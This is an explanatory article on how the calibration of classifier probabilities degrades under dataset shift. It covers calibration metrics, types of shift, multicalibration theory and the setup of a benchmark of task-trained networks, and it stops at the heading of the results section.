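# How calibration degrades under dataset shift in small task models and in large pretrained models

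## What calibration is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails. Most classifiers also give each class a probability. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. When a calibrated classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 inputs, about 80 of those choices are correct. The idea goes back to weather forecasting around 1950. It matters wherever people act on the probabilities, as when a hospital sends a doctor the scans on which a diagnostic model has low confidence.

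Engineers usually check calibration on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In use, the inputs often differ because of a new camera, another hospital or a change of season. Any such difference is called dataset shift, and it usually makes calibration worse. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that the calibration of networks trained for a single task worsened as the shift grew stronger. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found a slower decline in two families of large pretrained image models. Comparing such results requires care about how calibration is measured and what "large" means.

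### From logits to confidence

For each input, a neural-network classifier first computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The softmax function exponentiates each logit to make it positive, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers given with 0.67 confidence are right 67% of the time, and training may or may not make them so.

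*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that a language model computes its output with the same arithmetic. The model's input is the text so far, and its classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for perfect calibration formally. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the chosen class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Then

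$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is called top-label calibration because it concerns only the class the model picks. Lane (2025) surveys 82 metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and describes top-label calibration as the most common form, alongside two stricter ones. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match that class's frequency. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The stricter forms matter when an unlikely outcome is serious. For example, a 5% probability of a tumour should be accurate even though "no tumour" is the top answer.

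Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single answer is either right or wrong, so its outcome can never equal a confidence of 0.7. Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs and labels, so a model that is calibrated on one hospital's scans may not be calibrated on another's.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and plotting the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence (confidence higher than accuracy), and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The points for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, were close to the diagonal, while those for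 a more accurate 110-layer ResNet were well below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may involve only a few predictions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the counts back and reduces the picture to one number. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

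Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It has confidence 0.95 on 600 of them, and 93% of those are correct; it has confidence 0.70 on the other 400, and 66% of those are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.028. If the inputs then shift, and accuracy in the two groups falls to 80% and 50% while confidence stays the same, the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Accuracies of 97% and 74% before the shift would also have given an ECE of 0.028, but from underconfidence. On the shifted data, the model is overconfident in both groups, so lowering every confidence could improve calibration. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits $z$ by a single positive number $T$, which gives the probabilities $\text{softmax}(z/T)$. Confidence falls when $T$ is above 1 (with $T = 2$, the 0.67 computed earlier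 becomes 0.51) and rises when $T$ is below 1, but the predicted class stays the same.

### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\pi_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Lane and Ovadia and colleagues also divide by $K$, which makes scores a thousand times smaller on a benchmark with 1,000 classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log \pi_{i,y_i}$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Lower is better for both.

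Both are proper scoring rules: on average, no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. ECE lacks this property, and the algebra of the Brier score shows what it misses. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the binary case. Take a bin $k$ that holds a share $w_k$ of the predictions, with predicted probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$. The expected squared error in the bin is $p_k^2 - 2p_kq_k + q_k$, which equals $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k)$. Averaged over all the bins, with the shares $w_k$ as weights, the score splits into three parts:

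$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Reliability is the weighted average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$, which is like ECE but with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution is the weighted average of $(q_k - \bar{y})^2$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall frequency of the event. It is large when the model separates cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$, the Brier score from always predicting $\bar{y}$. For the 1,000 predictions above, with "the chosen answer is correct" as the event, the measures are as follows.

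| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 68.0% |
| Average confidence | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ECE | 0.028 | 0.170 |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.226 |
| Reliability part of the Brier score | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| NLL | 0.412 | 0.696 |

The Brier score rises by 0.096, but only 0.029 of that is miscalibration. The rest comes from the model giving more wrong answers, which would have raised the score even if its confidence had fallen to match its accuracy. A worse Brier score under shift therefore doesn't prove worse calibration. Unlike ECE, the Brier score can also be used to judge whether the model's confidences are more useful than a constant one. Assigning 0.68 to every answer would have scored 0.218, which is slightly better than the model's own confidences scored after the shift.

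NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than ECE or the Brier score does. In the example, the group with confidence 0.95 accounts for 55% of the rise in ECE, 73% of the rise in the Brier score and 81% of the rise in NLL. The final NLL of 0.696 is slightly above the 0.693 that would result from predicting 0.5 every time. NLL is therefore useful for detecting a model that is confidently wrong. However, as Lane notes, one example can dominate the average, since NLL is infinite if the model gives the correct label a probability of zero. A few mislabelled test items can also dominate it.

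Brier scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated a perfect model, which always gave the true risk, on cases whose risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its median score was 0.167. A model that added 0.1 to the true risks got a better score, 0.064, on a different population whose outcomes were easier to predict. Shifted data are in effect a different population, so it is safest to compare models on the same shifted test set.

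The Brier score also includes a loss from discarding information in the inputs, which calibration error leaves out. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to two equally large groups of inputs, and the event happens in 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. The model is calibrated because the event happens in 70% of cases overall, but its predictions don't reflect the difference between the groups. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) treats this lost information as a separate term, which here adds 0.04 to the Brier score.

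### Where ECE misleads

In the extreme case, a model can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. If 80% of emails are legitimate, a filter that labels every email legitimate with confidence 0.8 has an ECE of zero but catches no spam. Ovadia and colleagues note that, more generally, predicting the class frequencies for every input gives perfect calibration but no information. A low ECE under shift is therefore a good sign only if accuracy or a proper score is also acceptable.

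Calibration error is also hard to estimate from a finite test set. The true error depends on accuracy at each exact confidence level, but a test set seldom has two predictions at the same level. Grouping predictions into bins avoids this problem but introduces two errors. In wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, which lowers the estimate. Narrow bins hold few predictions, so their accuracies vary by chance, and because ECE counts every gap between accuracy and confidence as positive, this variation raises the estimate.

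Minderer and colleagues showed that the upward error depends on how accurate the model is. For the squared version of ECE, they derived the bias in a bin of $n_i$ predictions as

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The term $\text{Var}[A]$ equals accuracy times one minus accuracy. It is 0.09 in a bin where the model is right 90% of the time and 0.24 where it is right 60% of the time. With 100 predictions in the bin, that amounts to a typical chance error of 3 percentage points in the measured accuracy in the first case and 5 in the second. More bins mean fewer predictions in each, and the less accurate model suffers more.

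The number of bins can reverse a comparison between models. Minderer and colleagues measured ECE, after temperature scaling, for many versions of BiT, a family of pretrained image networks. ECE and classification error had an almost linear relationship, but the number of bins determined whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. They advise reading ECE and accuracy together, because the binning may change the ranking by ECE alone but rarely changes the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Because of the way ECE is calculated, the drop in accuracy under dataset shift also tends by itself to inflate the measured ECE of a model that starts well above 50% accuracy, even if its calibration has not changed.

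How large the error is depends mostly on the size of the test set. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. They drew samples of 200 predictions and computed ECE with the usual 15 bins of equal width. The estimates were large even though the model had no calibration error. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave better estimates. The bias also led to wrong choices of recalibration method. Choosing among three methods by standard ECE gave the best one for three of ten models, compared with seven for a version that adjusts the number of bins to the data.

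*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, every estimator of ECE can be badly wrong however much data it has. Estimation is more reliable when accuracy varies reasonably smoothly with confidence. The paper's own measure sorts predictions by probability, multiplies each prediction's error by its neighbour's and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring predictions are independent, so they average out and leave the miscalibration that the neighbours share. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data and measures how much it reduces the loss on the rest. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true calibration error.

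Most of the published evidence on shift predates these estimators and uses binned ECE. A rise in ECE from 0.03 to 0.17 on thousands of test items is far too big for binning to explain, but a difference of 0.01 between two models of unequal accuracy might be due to binning alone.

### Kinds of dataset shift

A dataset is a sample from the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes.

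In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes but each class looks the same. For example, if a model that diagnoses flu from symptoms is trained on summer patients and used in January, far more of its patients will have flu, but with the same symptoms. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. When a medical body lowers the blood-pressure reading that counts as hypertension, a patient whose reading is unchanged can move from healthy to hypertensive. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this kind of threshold change and concludes that a model can cope with it only through further learning, possibly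 with new labelled examples. In subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups within the data change, as when a speech recogniser trained mostly on adults is used in a children's toy.

Real shifts mix these. A hospital that buys a new scanner may also start to attract sicker patients.

Ovadia and colleagues also distinguish shifted inputs whose true label is still one of the model's classes from inputs that belong to none of them, such as a photograph of a house number given to an animal classifier. Researchers call both kinds "out-of-distribution", but they can measure calibration only on the first, because every answer the model can give for the second is wrong.

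### What "small" and "large" run together

Comparisons between small and large models usually change several things at once. The most obvious is parameter count, the number of adjustable weights, which ranges from 7.9 million to 936.5 million in the image models studied by Minderer and colleagues. But models called "large" do not always have more parameters. In most discussions of "large pretrained models", AlexNet, a 2012 network trained only on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), would be the small model compared with CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images and text. Yet AlexNet has 62.4 million parameters, while one version of CLIP has 25.5 million.

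Models also differ in whether they begin task training with random weights or, like pretrained models, with weights learned on other data. Small models can start either way. Some are trained by distillation, which means they learn to reproduce the outputs of a larger model.

Models also differ in the breadth of their training data. Minderer and colleagues varied the data while holding the parameter count fixed by comparing BiT models of identical design, some pretrained on 1.3 million images and others on about 300 million. Breadth also affects what counts as a shift. Cartoon dogs are new to a model trained only on photographs, but may not be new to one whose pretraining included drawings. If the second model is better calibrated on cartoons, the reason may simply be that its training data included them.

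Finally, models differ in how people adapt them to a task. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of the task, while prompting leaves the weights unchanged and describes the task in the input. For example, CLIP was given the names of the ImageNet classes as text and was not trained on ImageNet, whereas the other models in that study were. "In-distribution" has no exact meaning for a prompted model, because there is no training set for the task. A prompted language model also needs a rule for turning its output into a confidence, such as comparing the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". A small fine-tuned text classifier and a prompted language model with billions of parameters can differ in all these respects at once, so a gap in ECE between them is not enough to identify which difference caused it.

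## Why a change in the inputs breaks calibration

Covariate shift changes how often each input appears but not its right answer. A model stays calibrated under this shift if its confidence is right for each input, but it can lose calibration if its confidence is right only on average over inputs given the same confidence, because the shift can change the mix of those inputs.

### Right for each input, or right on average

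*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines covariate shift as the case where $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Here $p$ is the distribution of the training data (the source) and $q$ is the distribution of the data the model is used on (the target).

Suppose a model gives the exact probability of each label for each input. Its confidence $c(x)$ then equals $r(x)$, the probability that its answer to $x$ is correct. Covariate shift does not change $q(y \mid x)$, so it does not change $r(x)$ either. The model still has a 90% chance of being correct on each input where its confidence is 0.9, so its accuracy on any mix of these inputs is 90%. It stays calibrated under every covariate shift, provided it is also exact on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

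Ordinary calibration only requires $r(x)$ to average 0.9 over the inputs with confidence 0.9. Suppose a model answers 1,000 inputs, all with confidence 0.90. Of these, 800 come from group A, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other 200 come from group B, and it gets 70% of them right. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 correct answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If the mix is reversed, with 200 inputs from A and 800 from B, the model gets 190 + 560 = 750 right. Its accuracy falls to 75% while its confidence stays at 0.90, even though its accuracy within each group has not changed.

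A second model gives the same answers but reports 0.95 on group A and 0.70 on group B. The first model is coarse, meaning it reports the same confidence for inputs on which its chances of being right differ. The second is fine-grained, because it reports a different confidence for each group.

| | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|
| **80% A, 20% B** | | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
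| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| **20% A, 80% B** | | |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.178 |

The two models have the same ECE on the original mix, and their Brier scores differ by only 0.01. The direction of the calibration error depends on the shift. If only group A remained, the coarse model would be underconfident by 5 points. A model becomes overconfident when the shift increases the share of inputs on which it does badly.

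The same reasoning works for any number of groups. Covariate shift multiplies the weight of each input by the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For a model that was calibrated on the source, the gap that opens up at confidence $v$ is

$$\text{accuracy}_q(v) - v = \frac{\text{Cov}_p\bigl(w(x),\, r(x) \mid c(x) = v\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x) \mid c(x) = v\bigr]}$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.25 on group A and 4 on group B, the covariance is −0.15 and the denominator is 1. A gap arises only if the chance of being right varies among inputs with the same confidence and the shift favours inputs where that chance is higher or lower. A shift of any size leaves calibration unchanged if it is unrelated to $r(x)$ at each confidence level.

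The first ingredient is the information loss that the decomposition of the Brier score separates from miscalibration. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls it the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same confidence, which is 0.01 for the coarse model above.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because a dataset usually has only one label per input, which isn't enough to estimate that input's true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound by dividing the inputs that share a confidence into regions and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each. If inputs with confidence 0.7 fall into two regions, and the outcome occurs 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, the true probabilities vary by at least that much. Using this method, the researchers found grouping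 loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on shifted data.

Covariate shift can also change the ECE of a model that was never calibrated. In a synthetic test in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), the true probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the model predicts $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. The two are equal at $x = 0$, but at $x = 0.5$ the model predicts 0.92 and the true probability is 0.62. The model's error at each $x$ is fixed, but its ECE grows as the inputs move away from zero because more of them fall where its predictions are wrong.

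### Calibration within many groups

Nobody can check that a model is exact for every input. Multicalibration is a weaker demand that researchers can check. It requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 65 and smokers. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, state it as

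$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the predicted probability, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is ordinary calibration within that group. But $h$ can also be a graded weight, such as the density ratio $w$. If $w$ is in $\mathcal{H}$, the condition requires the errors to average zero at every level of prediction after they are weighted to match the target data, which means the model is calibrated on the target.

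A model that is calibrated separately in groups A and B meets the condition for any weight that is constant within each group, so it stays calibrated for every mix of A and B. It may not stay calibrated if the inputs within group B change.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, turned this into a theorem about estimating an average outcome in a new population. They use a weaker version of multicalibration, also known as multiaccuracy, which does not look at each level of prediction separately. It requires $|\mathbb{E}[c(X)(Y - f(X))]| \le \alpha$ for every function $c$ in a class, where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The theorem has two conditions:

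- The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in the source and the target.
- The class contains the density ratios from a chosen family of possible shifts.

The theorem then compares the model's average prediction on the target with a standard alternative, which reweights the source data to resemble that target. The model's error exceeds the alternative's by at most $\alpha$ plus a misspecification term, which measures how far the true density ratio is from the family and is zero if the family contains that ratio.

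The guarantee covers only the average. It rules out an average confidence of 90% with an accuracy of 75%, but it allows overconfidence at one level to cancel underconfidence at another. The stronger definition prevents this by requiring confidence to match accuracy at every level of $f(X)$.

An algorithm called MCBoost produces such models from labelled source data alone. It starts with any predictor and looks for a function in the class that correlates with the predictor's errors. It then adjusts the predictions to reduce that correlation, and repeats the two steps until it finds no correlation above the tolerance.

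Kim and colleagues tested the result on two American health surveys, predicting whether people would die within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. An ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) misestimated the target rate by 1.1 percentage points, and applying MCBoost reduced the error to 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8, but among those over 75 it rose from 0.5 to 2.2.

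Their second experiment shows how much the choice of functions matters. They simulated increasingly extreme shifts in survey data on voting. A version of MCBoost that searched for errors with decision trees kept its error low when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but did considerably worse when the shift came from a logistic formula.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a more general version in which the error bound grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest function in the class. They also treat a move to a single subgroup as a covariate shift that gives everyone else zero weight. The bound on the average error is then the tolerance divided by the subgroup's share of the source data. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 0.05 for a group that made up 20% of the source. For a group that made up 1%, it is 1, which rules out no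 possible error. The guarantee is therefore weakest for shifts towards inputs that were rare in training.

In their simulations, a random forest was often more accurate overall than a linear model but could still have larger errors within subgroups. MCBoost barely reduced these subgroup errors when the variables that defined the groups were missing from both the model and the correction step and there was no explicit split by group. No method can give different confidences to two groups that have identical inputs.

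### Calibration in several domains at once

Multicalibration needs a list of functions that covers the shift. Another approach is to collect data from several domains, such as hospitals, and require calibration in each. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier that gives a set of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of such patients are ill, and in another 95% are. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the pooled rate is 90% and the classifier appears perfectly calibrated. But the difference between the hospitals suggests that the classifier relies on something whose relation to illness varies between them, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues call such a relation a spurious correlation.

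A classifier calibrated in every training domain is provably invariant, meaning that a given prediction implies the same frequency of the predicted outcome in each domain. It is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) adds that calibration is likely to carry over to a new domain close to such a mixture.

Guaranteeing calibration in a domain outside the mixture requires stronger assumptions. The main theorem of Wald and colleagues covers a linear classifier for two classes whose frequencies are the same in every domain. Within each class, the features are normally distributed. Some features behave the same way in every domain, while the means and covariances of $d$ spurious features vary. If the classifier is exactly calibrated in more than $2d$ training domains, it gives zero weight to every spurious feature and is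 calibrated in every other domain of this kind. The theorem also requires the training domains to be in "general position", which excludes only coincidental arrangements. For the theorem to apply, one spurious feature requires at least three hospitals, and 100 require at least 201. A companion result for regression has a similar requirement and allows covariate shift in the inputs that cause the outcome.

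The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe it as motivation for their method rather than a full justification. They also ran experiments on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. On images of tissue from several hospitals, ordinary training gave 66.7% accuracy at a hospital not in the training data. Fine-tuning with a penalty for miscalibration in each training hospital raised this to 75.8%. In a second test, colour predicted the class of handwritten digits in training but misled the model in the new domain. Across the models they trained, average ECE in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new one. Both results support the idea that calibration across domains is a sign of stable features, but they measure accuracy under shift, so they don't directly show how well calibrated the models were in the new domain.

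### Inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees based on density ratios assume that the target contains only inputs that could have occurred in the source. Otherwise $p(x)$ is zero for some target inputs, and $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined. On those inputs, a model's confidence depends on how its learned function happens to extrapolate.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explained this for a common type of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made of linear layers and ReLUs therefore computes a piecewise linear function. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

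When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, with fixed slopes $v_k$ and constants $a_k$. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ and the other logits grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. With two classes and a gap equal to $\alpha$, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

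The theorem holds for almost every direction $x$, as long as no region gives two classes identical slopes. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't change the conclusion. If $T = 2$, the gap grows half as fast, and the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

The theorem also applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up the pixel values of random noise before the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers moved the CIFAR-10 inputs back into the valid range, the network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

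The effect was milder without any such manipulation. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise. Its confidence fell on the unfamiliar inputs but stayed far above 0.1, the confidence of a uniform prediction over ten classes. The house numbers and noise belong to none of those classes, so these results show how confidence changes but not how calibration does.

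Training can change how confident a network is near the training data. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 0.76.

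*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is roughly the class frequencies, which usually means low confidence. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the limit of very large inputs. Confidence can fall under the shifts that occur in practice and still rise when inputs are scaled up far enough. Lower confidence also doesn't ensure calibration, since accuracy may fall faster.

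Architecture also affects how confident a network becomes far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the softmax that takes most of the probability far from that data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. If everything passes through such a layer, the inputs to later layers are bounded, and so are the logits. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, use layer normalisation or close variants. The ReLU theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, although a bounded logit gap can still give a confidence of 0.999.

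### Label shift and changes in the right answer

A model that is exact for every input survives covariate shift but not label shift. Because label shift changes only the class frequencies and leaves $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each label:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_k p(k \mid x)\; q(k)/p(k)}$$

Suppose a model learned to diagnose flu from symptoms when half of the patients had it, and its probabilities were exact. In January, 80% of patients have flu, so the odds of flu are four times as high for every set of symptoms. If the model gives a patient a 0.70 probability of flu, the true probability is now 0.90. If it gives a patient 0.40, it predicts "no flu" with confidence 0.60, but the true probability of flu is 0.73, so that prediction is right only 27% of the time. The model is now underconfident when it predicts flu and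 overconfident when it predicts no flu. Anyone who knows the new class frequencies can correct the probabilities by adjusting the odds in the same way.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show a related failure in a simulation with three classes, whose frequencies change from 10%, 60% and 30% in the source data to 30%, 20% and 50% in the shifted data. They used the best possible predictor for the source data to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. On the shifted data, the uncorrected sets did not contain the true label at the chosen rate.

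Whether a change in class frequencies is label shift depends on the direction of cause and effect. Diseases cause symptoms, so it is reasonable to assume that flu looks the same in January as in July. An epidemic is therefore label shift, and even an exact model of flu would need correcting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) contrasts this with weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain. If it rains more often, rainy conditions have become more common. This is covariate shift, so an exact model of the weather would stay calibrated through a wet season.

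Concept shift changes $r(x)$ directly. After the medical body lowers its threshold for hypertension, a model that learned the old threshold wrongly classifies every patient between the two as healthy, possibly with a confidence of 0.99. Spurious correlations can produce the same effect. Suppose a classifier uses only the colour of a digit, and colour indicates the right class in 85% of the training images. A confidence of 0.85 is then calibrated. If colour indicates the right class in only 10% of new images, accuracy falls to 10% while confidence stays at 0.85.

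When the inputs lack information, a change in the mix of groups can look like concept shift. Suppose the model's inputs don't distinguish group A from group B. Reversing the mix then changes the probability of the label given those inputs. Accuracy falls from 90% to 75% as before, but now no model with those inputs could have told the groups apart.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such cases by letting the function $h$ depend on the label as well as the input. If the set of functions includes the density ratios of the possible targets, then adjusting the model's outputs could reduce its squared error on each of those targets by at most a small amount. However, a suitable model may not exist. For covariate shift, the exact probabilities always satisfy every condition, but when $h$ can depend on the label, a set that is too rich can require the model to predict each outcome perfectly,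 which is impossible when outcomes are partly random.

### What the theory predicts for coarse and fine models

Under covariate shift, two models with the same ECE on the source can have different ECEs on the target. The coarse model's calibration error should grow as the shift puts more weight on inputs it handles poorly, while the fine model's should stay small as long as the training data covered the new inputs. Calibration on the source can't be used to tell which model is coarse and which is fine. At equal ECE, a better Brier score suggests that a model is finer, because it means the model separates more of the cases with different outcomes.

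Accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier's individual probabilities are correct. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy but gives the wrong probability for every input. This is possible because accuracy only requires each probability to fall on the correct side of the decision threshold.

The guarantees above depend on which inputs a model separates, not on its parameter count or whether it was pretrained. A small model that separates groups A and B is therefore as safe against a change in their mix as a large one. Large pretrained models might be finer because they have learned features that distinguish more kinds of input, and a separate theorem links large networks to multicalibration under its own assumptions. Fineness doesn't protect small or large models against label shift or concept shift.

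Podkopaev and Ramdas consider it hopeless to reason about uncertainty on new data without some information about the type of shift, and the type of a real shift is seldom known. Theory also doesn't give a figure for how much accuracy varies among inputs that a real model assigns the same confidence, or for how closely the change in inputs from a new camera or hospital follows that variation. Both have to be measured on shifted data with known labels.

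## How small task-trained models behave as inputs drift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of calibration under shift. They trained each network for one task, shifted the test inputs by controlled amounts and compared seven methods of producing probabilities. Calibration worsened with shift for all seven methods, though by very different amounts.

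### The tasks and the shifts

| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | Larger and larger rotations or sideways moves |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | The same 16 corruptions |
| 20 Newsgroups, online posts | LSTM with 32 units, which reads one word at a time | Posts from ten groups absent from training |
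| Criteo, 37 million ad records | Network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of categorical values |

The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital artefacts. Sixteen kinds at five strengths make 80 shifted copies of each test set, and these collections of copies are called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The labels stay the same, so this is covariate shift. But heavily corrupted photographs were largely absent from the training data, so guarantees based on density ratios don't cover them.

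The Criteo network predicts whether someone will click on an ad, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The researchers gave each categorical value some probability of being replaced with a random one, and raised that probability to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

In the newsgroup test, the LSTM learned to sort posts into ten groups, with 95.5% accuracy, and was then given "shifted" posts from ten other groups. This test can show whether confidence falls, but calibration can't be measured on inputs that belong to none of a model's classes, so the benchmark's evidence on calibration under shift comes from images and ad records. Only ensembles consistently spread their probabilities more evenly on the unfamiliar posts, and temperature scaling made little difference.

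The simplest of the seven methods uses a single network's softmax probabilities unchanged. Temperature scaling adjusts them using unshifted validation data. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, switching off a random set of units each time, and averages the results. The ensembles average the predictions of ten networks that started from different random weights. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over samples from those ranges. The last two methods apply dropout or SVI only to the final layer, which takes less computation.

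### How far calibration fell

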